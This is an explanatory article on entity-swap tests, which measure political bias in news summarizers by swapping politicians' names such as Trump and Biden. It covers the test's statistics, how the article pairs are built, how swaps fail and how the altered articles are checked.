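# Entity-swap tests for political bias in automatic summarizers

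## What an entity-swap test compares, and why ordinary summaries are not enough

An entity-swap test checks whether an automatic summarizer treats politicians differently because of who they are. The tester takes a news article about one politician, replaces every mention of that person's name with another politician's (the entity swap), and gives both versions (an article pair) to the summarizer. Readers can compare the two summaries from a single pair directly, and the average difference across thousands of pairs indicates whether the name alone changes what the summarizer writes.

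Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, applied the method to political news. They took American articles from 2020 and 2021 about Donald Trump or Joe Biden and replaced the subject's name with the other man's, Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. They tested four summarizers from 2019 and 2020, which newer systems have since overtaken. The question has become more practical because Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser now offer to summarize whatever news page the reader has open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 such summaries in February and March 2026.

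### Summarizers, and one article pair

A summarizer turns a source text into a shorter one. An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) shows both kinds of summary for a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a moving observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive summary consists of three sentences copied whole, including a stray "Tough challenge:" at the start of one. The abstractive summary uses one sentence to cover his walks over the Grand Canyon, over Niagara Falls and between Chicago skyscrapers, which the article describes in two.

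Extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, which keeps them faithful to it but risks repetition and awkward transitions. Abstractive summaries read better but can contain hallucinations, which are claims the article does not support. In a swap test, a changed name can affect an extractive summary only by changing which sentences are picked, while an abstractive summarizer may also reword a sentence, leave the name out, or add something.

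Around 2019, developers usually built a summarizer by taking a language model trained on general text and training it further on articles paired with summaries. Zhou and Tan's four summarizers, one extractive and three abstractive, come from that period. Zhang and colleagues date the next stage from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Since then, users have been able to ask a general chat model for a summary without training it for the task. Chat models normally write their own sentences, so they count as abstractive.

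In an example from Zhou and Tan's appendix, PEGASUS, an abstractive model from Google, summarizes a 2021 article about the White House and cyber defenses before and after a swap. The table paraphrases the two summaries sentence by sentence.

| Article names Biden (original) | Article names Trump (altered) |
|---|---|
| The White House is signaling that critical infrastructure companies must improve their cyber defenses. | The same sentence. |
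| President Joseph Biden signed a national security memorandum on Wednesday. | The announcement follows several high-profile cyberattacks on companies and government agencies this year. |
| Biden warned that a major cyberattack could lead to a "real shooting war" with a major power. | The private sector owns and operates almost 90% of critical infrastructure. |

Neither summary looks wrong, but the left-hand one names the president twice and reports two things he did, while the right-hand one never names Trump. This single pair proves very little, because Zhou and Tan picked it to illustrate a pattern, and any small edit may change which sentences a summarizer chooses. The evidence has to come from the average over many pairs.

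### Why not just compare summaries of real articles?

Real articles about Trump already differ from real articles about Biden, so differences between their summaries may not come from the summarizer. An entity-swap test therefore compares summaries of the same article with the names swapped, even though swapping names takes more work than collecting real articles and produces false ones.

Zhou and Tan's collection holds 157,648 articles that mention Trump but not Biden, and 85,952 that mention Biden but not Trump. The Biden articles are longer, averaging 808 words against 745. After the inauguration in January 2021, the Trump articles become less frequent and the Biden articles more frequent. Zhou and Tan also suggest that Trump is more often the focus of stories about impeachment, and Biden of stories about infrastructure. An impeachment story is about a person, while an infrastructure story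 is largely about money, roads and Senate votes. Even a summarizer with no sensitivity to names would therefore probably name Trump more often in the first kind of story than Biden in the second, just by summarizing the content. Statisticians call this problem confounding, because the name and the content vary together and their effects cannot be separated by comparing the summaries.

Confounding affects even the largest current audit. Xia and colleagues had a language model label 13,777 real articles, and the summaries that three browsers made of them, by their stance toward each party. Of the articles favorable to Republicans, 41.2% received a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of the articles hostile to Republicans. For articles about Democrats, the two rates were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the browsers tone down praise of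 Republicans more often than criticism of them.

Xia and colleagues then read 20 of the articles with their 60 summaries and found another explanation. Favorable articles tend to express their stance through framing and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary, while hostile articles tend to consist of substantive criticism, which a faithful summary has to keep. Articles hostile to Republicans were usually about that criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles praising Republicans. The asymmetry therefore stems at least partly from the articles.

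The audit's data don't show how much of the asymmetry comes from the summarizers rather than the articles. All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the articles can't explain differences between browsers. Edge neutralized 53% of the pro-Republican articles and Comet 31%, while their rates on the anti-Republican articles were close, at 24% and 20%. Edge therefore seems to handle pro-Republican content differently from Comet. But the asymmetry appears in all three browsers, and comparing them doesn't show how much of that shared pattern comes from the summarizers. Measuring that would require keeping the article the same and changing the party.

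Parliamentary debates raise the same difficulty. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarize debates of the European Parliament. The summaries tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate and represented non-English speakers less faithfully, while left-of-centre parties fared better. These influences can overlap. A party whose members often speak mid-debate would be underrepresented even if party had no effect on the summarizer's output.

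### A simulation with known answers

In an audit of real products, the true amount of bias is unknown, so we can't check whether a measure of it is accurate. To make that check possible, Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, wrote toy summarizers whose bias they knew in advance. They studied gender bias, but the same approach applies to bias between politicians.

They used CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, and counted gendered words such as "he", "she", "mother" and "father". In the articles, 62% of these words were male. The bias score is the total variation distance between the gender shares in the summaries and a set of reference shares. With two groups, this is the gap between the female share in the summaries and the reference female share. The score is zero under a uniform reference only if half of the gendered words in the summaries are female,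 and under an adjusted reference only if 38% are, as in the articles.

Steen and Markert also used two short word lists to sort the articles by topic, with words like "league" and "season" for sport and "husband" and "children" for family. Only 14% of the gendered words in the sport articles were female, compared with 49% in the family articles. Four summarizers that select sentences from the source then produced summaries. The last column of the table is derived from the two scores.

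| Picker | Rule | Score, uniform reference | Score, adjusted reference | Implied female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Three random sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 | 35% |
| Lead | The first three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 | 38% |
| Topic | Random sentences: six from a sport article, one from a family article, three from any other | 0.26 | 0.14 | 24% |
| Sexist | The three sentences with the most male words in sport articles and the most female words in family articles; random elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 48% |

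Under the uniform reference, the deliberately sexist rule appears the least biased of the four, scoring 0.02, while picking sentences at random scores 0.15. Women were already so rare in sport articles that the sexist rule could hardly make them rarer, but it had plenty of room to add them in family articles. Together, these effects bring women's overall share close to one half, even though every choice the rule made followed a stereotype.

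Adjusting for the articles corrects the scores of Random and Lead, but not the ranking. Topic does not use gender, yet it still scores higher than Sexist (0.14 against 0.10) because it takes more sentences from sport articles, which are mostly about men.

Topic's readers do see fewer women, so its score is fair if the concern is what reaches the reader. But the score cannot show whether a summarizer responds to gender or mentions fewer women for some other reason. The simulation is deliberately artificial, and the reversal is stronger on some datasets than on others. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the adjusted scores of Topic and Sexist were 0.05 and 0.04, practically a tie. Still, a measure that cannot reliably identify a summarizer built to be sexist is poorly suited to finding subtler bias in a real one.

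Both references are still in use. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 language models on bundles of articles from left, centre and right outlets. One of their measures scores a summary higher for giving the three leanings equal space, and another for keeping the proportions of the input. Both standards are reasonable for a digest of several sources, but neither isolates the effect of a name on the summary.

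An entity swap would distinguish Sexist from the other three sentence pickers. If we change a man to a woman in a sport article, Random, Lead and Topic choose sentences exactly as before, but Sexist skips sentences it would otherwise have chosen.

### The quantity a swap test estimates

Call the two politicians A and B. A feature, written f, is any number computed from a summary, such as how many times it names the politician. The test estimates

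Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( E[ f(S(xᵢ, B)) ] − E[ f(S(xᵢ, A)) ] )

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N articles, and (xᵢ, B) is that article with B's name in it. S(xᵢ, B) is the summary the summarizer produces from it, and f(S(xᵢ, B)) is the feature's value in that summary. E is the expected value, the average over all the summaries the summarizer might produce from the same text. Σ sums over the articles, and dividing by N gives the mean.

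Δ uses an expected value because many summarizers choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same article can differ. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats a language model's output as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the input. Changing any of these may change Δ, so each value of Δ applies only to one summarizer with one set of settings.

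The paired difference for an article pair is the feature's value in one summary minus its value in the other. In the cyber-defense example, if A is Biden, B is Trump and f is the number of times the summary names the politician, the paired difference is 0 − 2 = −2. A test averages these differences over the whole collection.

Δ is an average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. *CEBaB* (2022) defines the same kind of quantity for language models in general, using restaurant reviews. One example is the average change in a model's output if a review's verdict on the food went from positive to negative. A summarizer can process both versions of every article, so each article serves as its own comparison. In a medical trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so researchers must compare groups to estimate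 what would have happened otherwise.

A little algebra shows what the easier method, comparing real articles about A with real articles about B, would have measured instead. Write g(x, A) for the expected feature value when article x names A. The easier method computes the mean of g(x, B) over B's articles minus the mean of g(x, A) over A's articles. Adding and subtracting the mean of g(x, A) over B's articles splits this into two parts:

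- **Effect of the name:** the mean of g(x, B) − g(x, A) over B's articles.
- **Effect of the content:** the mean of g(x, A) over B's articles, minus the mean of g(x, A) over A's articles.

The easier method measures only the sum of the name's effect and the content's effect. Suppose a summarizer names the central politician three times in any impeachment story and once in any infrastructure story, regardless of who that politician is. If all of A's articles are about impeachment and all of B's are about infrastructure, the easier method gives a difference of −2, even though the name has no effect and the content accounts for the whole difference. A swap test measures the name's effect directly. Topic, length, tone and sentence order are the same on both sides of each subtraction, so none of them can produce a difference by itself.

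An article's content can still change the size of a name's effect, so the result depends on which articles are averaged. Editing Biden articles to name Trump and editing Trump articles to name Biden are separate tests, and Zhou and Tan ran both. Averaging can also hide bias when opposite effects cancel. The sexist sentence picker would favor the male version of a sport article and the female version of a family article. CNN/DailyMail has similar numbers of sport and family articles (4,222 and 4,317), so its overall Δ for mentions could be near zero. Computing Δ separately by topic would reveal the bias.

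Changing the name also changes how well it fits the events, since Trump did not sign Biden's memorandum. The swap does not control for this, and a later section covers how it affects the interpretation of Δ.

### Where the method comes from

The question "what if this had been someone else?" entered machine learning through work on decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a predictor counterfactually fair if the distribution of its predictions for a person would stay the same had that person belonged to a different group. This definition is demanding because changing someone's group also changes whatever follows from it. In one of their examples, people of a certain race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then treats them unfairly, even if its formula doesn't include race. Applying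 the definition requires a causal model of how race, cars and accidents are related.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped identity words in online comments and measured how the swaps changed a toxicity classifier's scores. The classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The researchers point out that such a test changes words in a text, not the identities of actual people, so it avoids the hard question of what it would mean to change a person's race. They also warn that the two versions do not always deserve the same score, as when a phrase is an insult with one word and meaningless with the other.

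Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, moved from groups to named individuals. Their toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. To measure such effects across a collection X of real comments, they replaced a pronoun in each comment x with a name n and defined

ScoreSens(n) = E[ f(xₙ) − f(x) ], averaged over the comments x in X

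where f is the model's score, x the comment with its pronoun, and xₙ the comment with the name. On Reddit comments some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

Δ is closely related to ScoreSens. Subtracting ScoreSens for A from ScoreSens for B cancels the pronoun version and leaves the average of f(x_B) − f(x_A). The main difference is what f stands for. A toxicity model returns a number, so f is the model itself, but a summarizer returns text, so the tester has to decide which number to compute from it. Prabhakaran and colleagues also concede that names carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive different sentiment scores. They rely on trends over a varied collection of sentences rather than any one sentence.

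### What "bias" means in a swap test

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a summarizer treats different names, one that persists on average over many articles and exceeds what chance would produce. This is close to what Steen and Markert call representation bias, where a summarizer produces different summaries for similar content about different groups. They add that such a difference is not necessarily harmful.

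Zhou and Tan are equally careful with the word "bias". They use it for significant differences in how summaries represent a person, and they decline to call their results "anti-Trump/anti-conservative". One possible reason is that dropping Trump's name can hurt or help him. In the cyber-defense pair it removes credit for an official act, but in a story about his impeachment it would spare him some blame. A count of names would show a difference in the same direction in both cases, so deciding whether either is unfair requires a further argument.

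## Building the article pairs

A tester builds the pairs in six steps: choose the politicians, select the articles, list the forms of each name, make the replacements, check the results, and discard the articles that can't be fixed. If the altered articles share a flaw that the originals lack, the flaw won't average out across pairs, and its effect on Δ will look just like an effect of the name.

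### Choosing politicians and articles

Two politicians are easiest to swap when sentences about one also fit the other. Trump, Biden, Obama and Bush are all men who have been president, so "he" can stay unchanged everywhere and "President" can stay in many places. Zhou and Tan point out that swapping a man and a woman may need extra processing to change the pronouns. The surname should also be easy to find in the text. "Biden" is rare outside one family, but "Bush" could refer to either of two presidents, a former governor of Florida, or a plant.

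Better-known politicians provide more articles to work with. Among the 2020 and 2021 articles that name any US politician, 62.9% name Trump, Biden or both. When Zhou and Tan repeated the study with Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer, then the party leaders in the Senate, they had only 18,563 and 10,806 articles, respectively, and the differences between the summaries were weaker. They suspect this is because the two senators appear too rarely in the news, and therefore in the models' training data.

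The articles come from the NOW corpus (News on the Web), a large collection of online news. Zhou and Tan kept cleanly extracted US articles from January 1, 2020 to December 31, 2021 that have at most 5,000 words and name either Trump or Biden, but not both. Nearly twice as many articles qualified for Trump as for Biden.

The two-year window covers a campaign, an election and a handover, so both men were constantly in the news, but their offices changed partway through. Replacing "President Trump" with "President Biden" is harmless if the article can't be dated from its text, but in a story about the White House in March 2020, it gives Biden an office he did not yet hold.

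The length limit probably excludes few articles, since the average article is far shorter. But it removes the longest profiles, which tend to contain the most detail about a politician as a person.

The rule that only one of the two names may appear has the largest consequences. It prevents "Biden defeated Trump" from becoming "Trump defeated Trump", but it also excludes most coverage of direct rivalry, including debates, head-to-head polls, election night and the attacks each man made on the other. Readers may most want to know about bias in summaries of these stories, which the test cannot measure. The loss is probably uneven, because a 2020 campaign story about Biden could hardly avoid naming Trump, then the sitting president, while a late-2021 story about Biden's administration easily could.

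Swapping the two names with each other would make some of these articles usable, turning "Biden defeated Trump" into "Trump defeated Biden". Both names would appear in both versions, and the tester would compare how the summaries treat each role when a different man fills it. That is a different test, with more false history in each article, and Zhou and Tan used the simpler design.

The rule has to cover every name the tester plans to insert. One of the Biden articles in Zhou and Tan's examples mentions that Biden served two terms as Obama's vice president, so replacing Biden with Obama would make Obama his own vice president.

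An article enters the collection even if it mentions the politician only once in passing. A story about a school board may name Trump once, in the fifteenth paragraph, and its summary will rarely name him in either version. Many such articles pull Δ toward zero. A tester could require three or more mentions, which would leave a smaller collection where each swap could affect the summary more. The result would then describe articles about the politician rather than news in general.

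### Listing the forms of a name

News articles refer to the same person in several ways, so the tester needs a table that pairs the forms of one name with those of the name that replaces it. Zhou and Tan used such a table for Trump and Biden, and similar ones for Obama and Bush.

| Kind of form | What comes before "Trump" | What comes before "Biden" |
|---|---|---|
| No middle name | "Donald" or "D." | "Joe", "Joseph" or "J." |
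| Middle name or initial | "Donald", then "J." or "John" | "Joe" or "Joseph", then "R." or "Robinette" |

When a form has several possible replacements, the first in the list is the default, so "Donald Trump" becomes "Joe Biden" and never "Joseph Biden". The table has no row for the surname alone, although Zhou and Tan also swapped it in the published examples.

Longer forms of a name have to be replaced before shorter ones. If a program starts with the surname, "Joe Biden" becomes "Joe Trump", and the program can no longer find the full name. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) replaces the full name first, then each remaining word of the name according to its position. If Rupert Grint takes the place of Daniel Radcliffe, a later "Radcliffe" becomes "Grint" and a later "Daniel" becomes "Rupert".

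Replacing first names on their own is risky in political news. If an article about Biden also quotes Joe Manchin, then a Democratic senator, replacing "Joe" with "Donald" would change Manchin's name too. *What's in a Name?* (2020) also swaps first names for first names and last names for last names, and uses the last name when a case is ambiguous. For well-known politicians, it is safer to leave isolated first names unchanged and check them by hand, because reporters seldom call such politicians by first name alone.

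The default mapping loses information because it changes both "Joe Biden" and "Joseph Biden" to "Donald Trump". Before comparing summaries, Zhou and Tan put the original name back into the summary of the altered article where that made sense. The summary of the original article may then say "Joseph Biden" where the restored one can only say "Joe Biden". When they compared word frequencies for the Biden articles, "joseph" was among the words most typical of the original summaries for all four summarizers. The mapping alone could produce that difference. A tester can avoid the problem by changing every "Joseph Biden" to "Joe Biden" in the original article before making the pair.

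Much of what identifies a politician is not in the table at all:

- **Titles** such as "the former vice president", which stay in place and now describe Trump.
- **Relatives.** A rule for the bare surname turns Jill Biden into Jill Trump, who does not exist. If the rule skips her, Jill Biden stays in the article as the wife of Donald Trump.
- **Party labels**, as in "the Democrat told reporters".
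- **Nicknames**, such as "Sleepy Joe" or "The Donald".
- **Pronouns**, which cause no trouble between two men.

Words that contain the name are a separate problem. The table doesn't list them, but at some point the replacement seems to have changed parts of longer words. One of the altered summaries refers to a "bidenublican" faction of the Republican Party, presumably from "Trumpublican", and "bidenism" appears in the comparison of word frequencies. A program that does this will also turn "trumpeted" into "bideneted". Matching only whole words prevents that, but leaves "Trumpian" in an article that is supposed to be about Biden. A list of exceptions is worth making because neither method is right for every word.

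### Ways of making the edit

Replacement from a table is fast and easy to inspect, and it applies the same rules to every article. But it works on strings of letters, with no information about whom they refer to. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a collection of questions about texts with altered names, lists the typical errors among its limitations: pronouns and abbreviations still refer to the old entity, and some replacements are grammatical but implausible, such as a foreign city in "born in [City], Illinois".

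More elaborate rules can prevent some of these errors. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote a program that swaps gendered and racial words in a language model's answers. It makes all the changes in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". Two successive passes would turn both words into the same one. English "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and the program uses the neighboring words to select the right one, so "gave her the report" becomes "gave him the report", while "her manager" becomes "his manager". However, it doesn't track which person each word refers to. In one example, the swap is meant for the writer of an email, but it also changes the recipient from Mr. Smith to Ms. Smith.

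To tell people apart, a program needs to know which expressions refer to whom. A coreference chain is the list of all expressions in a text that refer to the same person, such as "Melissa Levin", "Ms. Levin" and "she". Steen and Markert edited whole chains. They used newspaper and news agency articles from OntoNotes, a collection in which human annotators had already marked the names and the chains, and went through each article as follows:

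1. Find every chain in which at least one expression contains a person's name. Treat a name outside any chain as a chain of its own.
2. Work out the first and last name. A single word after "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms." is the last name. Otherwise, the most frequent final word is the last name, and the most frequent earlier word is the first name.
3. Label each expression as a full name, first name, last name, pronoun or title.
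4. Assign the person a gender and a new first name, and change each expression to match its label.

The main gender test kept the last names. Twenty versions were generated from each of 683 articles, for a total of 13,660 texts. Pronouns and titles change along with the name, so a swap between a man and a woman reads much better than a simple replacement would.

The method has gaps that would matter more in a political test than they did in Steen and Markert's gender test. The annotators had marked the whole phrase "the Bush administration" as an organization, so the program did not recognize "Bush" as a person and left the name unchanged. Steen and Markert could accept this because the phrase carries no gender. In a swap test on presidents, the same gap would leave "the Trump administration" in thousands of articles about Biden. Annotated articles are also scarce. For news from 2020 and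 2021, a tester would have to find the chains with an automatic tool, and Steen and Markert chose annotated articles partly because such tools may be biased themselves.

Their program also left descriptive nouns unchanged, which produced phrases like "Chairman Diane Sasser". To see whether this mattered, they edited such words by hand in 100 articles and ran the summarizers again. The scores for whether men or women were more likely to appear in a summary hardly changed, and Steen and Markert conclude that the extra editing made no significant difference. But one of their measures, how easily a simple classifier can tell from a summary whether the article was about men or women, rose for six of the seven summarizers. For Llama-2 70B, a chat model from Meta, it rose from 0.10 to 0.26, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. This is probably because a word like "chairwoman" reveals which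 version was summarized. Each extra word the tester changes for plausibility adds a difference that can reach the summary even if the summarizer treats men and women the same.

Human editors can avoid most of these errors, but only on a small scale. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, wrote male and female versions of 450 news sentences by hand, so that each version fits any politician of that gender. They also rejected sentences that would become misleading with another name, such as one containing "US President Donald Trump". In effect, their rules exclude any sentence that contains an event or role identifying the original person, or that describes a relationship with someone else too specific to transfer.

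Under these rules, they rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with the German Social Democrats and one that calls Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF. They accepted a sentence that criticizes José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, for agreeing to meet the president of Uzbekistan, since many politicians could have held such a meeting. They also accepted one that recommends closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, which seems too lenient, because few of today's politicians could take Mussolini's place. Whole articles would rarely pass these rules, because a news report is usually written about something a particular person did.

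A language model can rewrite a whole text at once, changing pronouns and titles consistently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Meta's Llama 3 to change the gender of the person described in social workers' notes. "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman", a change that a short list of word swaps might have missed.

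The model may also correct a spelling mistake, smooth a clumsy sentence or soften a harsh word. If it does so in only one version, the pair no longer differs by gender alone. Rickman therefore ran every note through Llama 3 twice. In the first pass, the model was told to reproduce the note exactly, but in practice it also corrected spelling and punctuation. The second pass changed the gender in this corrected text, so both versions contain the same corrections. Llama 3 was also one of the summarizers being tested. Testers should avoid this overlap where possible, because a model may handle text in its own style differently.

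Demir and colleagues separated the jobs further when they built their pairs of test questions. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote both versions of each question, and an OpenAI model checked that they sounded natural and still made sense. This guards against a model approving its own mistakes, though both models could miss the same ones.

A substitution table with careful rules is still the most practical way to start swapping political entities across hundreds of thousands of articles, because anyone can read the rules and see what they changed. Language models are more useful afterward, for finding the articles where the rules failed.

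### Swaps that fail

An altered article is always false in one sense, since it reports that Trump did something Biden did. A swap fails when the altered text also contradicts itself or well-known facts about the person. Zhou and Tan's published summaries contain several failed swaps, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of failure | What the altered summary contains |
|---|---|
| Grammatical error | A "bidenublican" faction of the Republican Party |
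| False biography | A writer who helped with the book "Biden: The Art of the Deal" |
| False biography | Donald Trump, aged 78, whose wife and infant daughter died in a car accident in 1972 |
| Wrong office | A woman who joined Trump's Senate staff in the late 1970s |
| Impossible event | Joe Biden's second impeachment trial |
| Impossible event | 81 million people voting for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris |

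Nonwords like "bidenublican" are the easiest swap errors to find, because a spelling checker flags them. Others need a grammar check, such as when replacing "Trump" with "Obama" turns "a Trump adviser" into "a Obama adviser", or when swapping a man's name with a woman's leaves the wrong pronouns. Better rules can fix nearly all of these errors without changing the content.

False biographical details are harder to handle because the sentences containing them are grammatical. A table that replaces every "Trump" will also rename his book *The Art of the Deal*, along with Trump Tower and Trump University. A list of protected phrases would keep the title intact, but "Trump: The Art of the Deal" would then appear in an article about Biden. The bereavement and the age attributed to Trump are Biden's, taken from an article written for his inauguration in January 2021, when Trump was 74. No entry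 in a name table could repair that article, because it is about Biden's life.

Swapping names can also create less obvious errors about the offices people held. "President" fits both Biden and Trump, but "Senate staff" does not fit Trump, who never sat in the Senate. Another altered summary, of an article about a worldwide shortage of computer chips, refers to "the former Biden administration" when Biden had just taken office. A program could detect this error from a date in the article if the tester gave it a list of who held which office and when.

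Events that become impossible after a swap tend to be the largest stories about a politician. Trump's second impeachment, for example, was a major story of early 2021. Discarding articles about such events would leave a set that is easier to swap but less representative of the news about him. Swaps also fail differently in each direction. Articles about Trump mention impeachments and hotels, whereas articles about Biden mention a long Senate career and eight years as vice president. Altered Trump and Biden articles may therefore be implausible to different degrees.

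The article mentioning Kamala Harris passed the selection rules despite being unsuitable, because it named Biden and not Trump. A name table would not flag Harris. To catch such cases, a tester needs a list of people closely tied to each politician, such as running mates, spouses, children and chiefs of staff. Any article that names one of them goes to a reviewer.

A summary doesn't always show whether a mistake came from the edit or from the summarizer. The sentences about the bereavement and about Harris come from PreSumm, Zhou and Tan's extractive summarizer, so the altered article must have contained them. PEGASUS and the other abstractive models can add errors. From an unaltered article about the poet Amanda Gorman, PEGASUS produced a summary in which Vice President Joe Biden read her inaugural poem. Gorman read it herself, at the ceremony where Biden became president. Testers should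 check whether an error appears in the altered article before attributing it to the swap.

While building the pairs, the tester should record which altered articles conflict with well-known facts, because such conflicts affect how Δ can be interpreted.

### Checking the altered articles

The easiest check is to compare sentence and word counts. Swapping "Joe Biden" for "Donald Trump" should change neither the number of sentences nor the number of words in each. Rickman dropped any pair in which these counts differed, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". This check matters most for texts that a language model has rewritten, since the model may have added or dropped a sentence. But equal counts don't prove that the texts match, because a model can change the tone without changing the counts, for example by replacing "claimed" with "said".

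Before editing, Rickman also removed notes if the swap would have changed the situation described, such as notes about domestic violence or a history of mastectomy. The 2,030 notes with at least 200 words yielded 617 pairs after these exclusions, the removal of duplicates, a 500-word maximum and the counting check. The political equivalent would be to remove articles about impeachment or Biden's years in the Senate before making any replacements.

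A second check is for text that the program should not change. Demir and colleagues protect quotations, web and email addresses, and fixed phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House", in which a color does not describe a person. The protection for fixed phrases is easy to adapt to politicians' names, but quotations are harder. If a senator says "Biden kept his promise" and the program protects the quotation, the altered article about Trump still contains Biden's name, and the summarizer may repeat it. If the program changes the quotation, the senator appears to praise Trump, which they may never have done. Changing the quotation is usually better for a swap test, because leaving the old name in place defeats the purpose. The tester should then keep the altered articles out of circulation, because they attribute invented words to real people.

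Swapping back is a stricter check. The tester applies the reverse replacement to the altered article and compares the result with the original, character by character. Demir and colleagues designed their rules so that applying them twice restores the original text. The Zhou and Tan table would fail this check whenever an article says "Joseph Biden", because the name comes back as "Joe Biden". If the program also replaces parts of words, a Biden article that contains "Trumpism" would fail too, because the first swap leaves that word unchanged and the second turns it into "Bidenism". The check finds every place where the rules lose information, but it misses mistakes that the reverse swap undoes. For example, Jill Biden becomes Jill Trump and then Jill Biden again, so the article passes.

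A reviewer can catch an error like that only by reading the article. Reading a random sample of altered articles also lets the reviewer estimate how often swaps fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n articles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A reviewer who finds no failures in 100 articles can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, with 95% confidence. In the Trump-only collection, a 3% failure rate would still mean thousands of faulty articles.

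A language model can read all the pairs. Demir and colleagues also had their reviewing model sort each pair by whether the two versions call for the same answer. One reason for putting a pair in the "different" group was that one version was factually impossible. The tester could label political articles in a similar way, then compute Δ with and without the flagged articles. If the two values are close, failed swaps are not causing the result. A person should still check a sample of the labels.

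The last check is on the quality of the summaries, which may get worse if altering an article makes it unnatural. To test for this, Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate how well each summary captured the important content, from one to five. The table compares the average ratings for the original articles with those for articles altered so that half of the people were male and half female.

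| Summarizer | Altered articles | Original articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, trained on XSum | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Pegasus, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 4.57 | 4.70 |
| BART, trained on XSum | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 4.81 | 4.86 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.50 | 3.85 |
| Llama-2 13B | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.00 | 4.99 |

Steen and Markert conclude that their edits did no meaningful damage, because each average for the altered articles lies within one standard deviation of the original score. This standard is lenient because the standard deviation describes how much individual summaries vary, and a real effect can shift an average over hundreds of summaries by much less than that. For Llama-2 7B, the average drops by 0.35. If the 1,366 ratings of altered articles and 683 ratings of originals are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08,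 so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. For most of the other models the drop is small or absent, although the two larger Llama models score so close to five that this rater could hardly have detected a loss.

In their study such a drop does little harm, because the male and female versions are both altered. In Zhou and Tan's pairs only one version is. Damage from editing then falls on one side of every subtraction. Running the swap in both directions helps to separate the damage from the effect of the name. Suppose that putting Biden in place of Trump changes a feature by n, and that editing an article changes it by d, whoever the new name belongs to. Subtracting the original's value from the altered one's gives

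- Trump articles edited to name Biden: n + d
- Biden articles edited to name Trump: −n + d

Half the difference between the two results is n, and half their sum is d. If the first swap raises the average number of mentions by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 0.1, the name accounts for 0.3 and the editing for 0.2. This assumes that n and d are the same in both collections, which is doubtful when Trump articles and Biden articles fail in different ways. A tester could also start from articles about a third politician and put Trump in one copy and Biden in the other, so that both versions are altered. Another option is to insert control names, which the next section covers.

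### One article, edited step by step

Take this invented report, in which the mayor is fictional too:

> President Joseph Biden visited a repaired bridge in Dayton on Tuesday. Biden told workers that the city had waited long enough. "Biden kept his word," said Mayor Ann Keller, a fellow Democrat. Jill Biden joined him for lunch. He flew back to the White House that evening.

The report names Biden and not Trump, and is short enough, so it qualifies. The tester wants a version about Trump.

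The program first replaces the full name "Joseph Biden" with "Donald Trump", then replaces the surname wherever it appears alone, including in the mayor's quotation. It skips "Jill Biden" because she is on its list of relatives. The altered report begins well, but the third sentence still calls the mayor "a fellow Democrat", and the fourth says that Jill Biden has lunch with Donald Trump.

The tester could write "a fellow Republican" and "Melania Trump". Then the two versions would differ in a party label and a second person's name, and a feature that counts party names would show a difference that the tester had put there. It is better to remove both details from both versions. The original also needs "Joe" in place of "Joseph", so that swapping back will restore it. The finished pair looks like this:

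| Biden version | Trump version |
|---|---|
| President Joe Biden visited a repaired bridge in Dayton on Tuesday. Biden told workers that the city had waited long enough. "Biden kept his word," said Mayor Ann Keller. He flew back to the White House that evening. | President Donald Trump visited a repaired bridge in Dayton on Tuesday. Trump told workers that the city had waited long enough. "Trump kept his word," said Mayor Ann Keller. He flew back to the White House that evening. |

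Each version has four sentences, of 11, 10, 8 and 9 words. The two texts are identical except that the left-hand one names Biden and the right-hand one names Trump. Both men held every office mentioned, and the text gives no year that would show which of them was president at the time. The tester keeps the pair and notes that one sentence and one phrase were cut.

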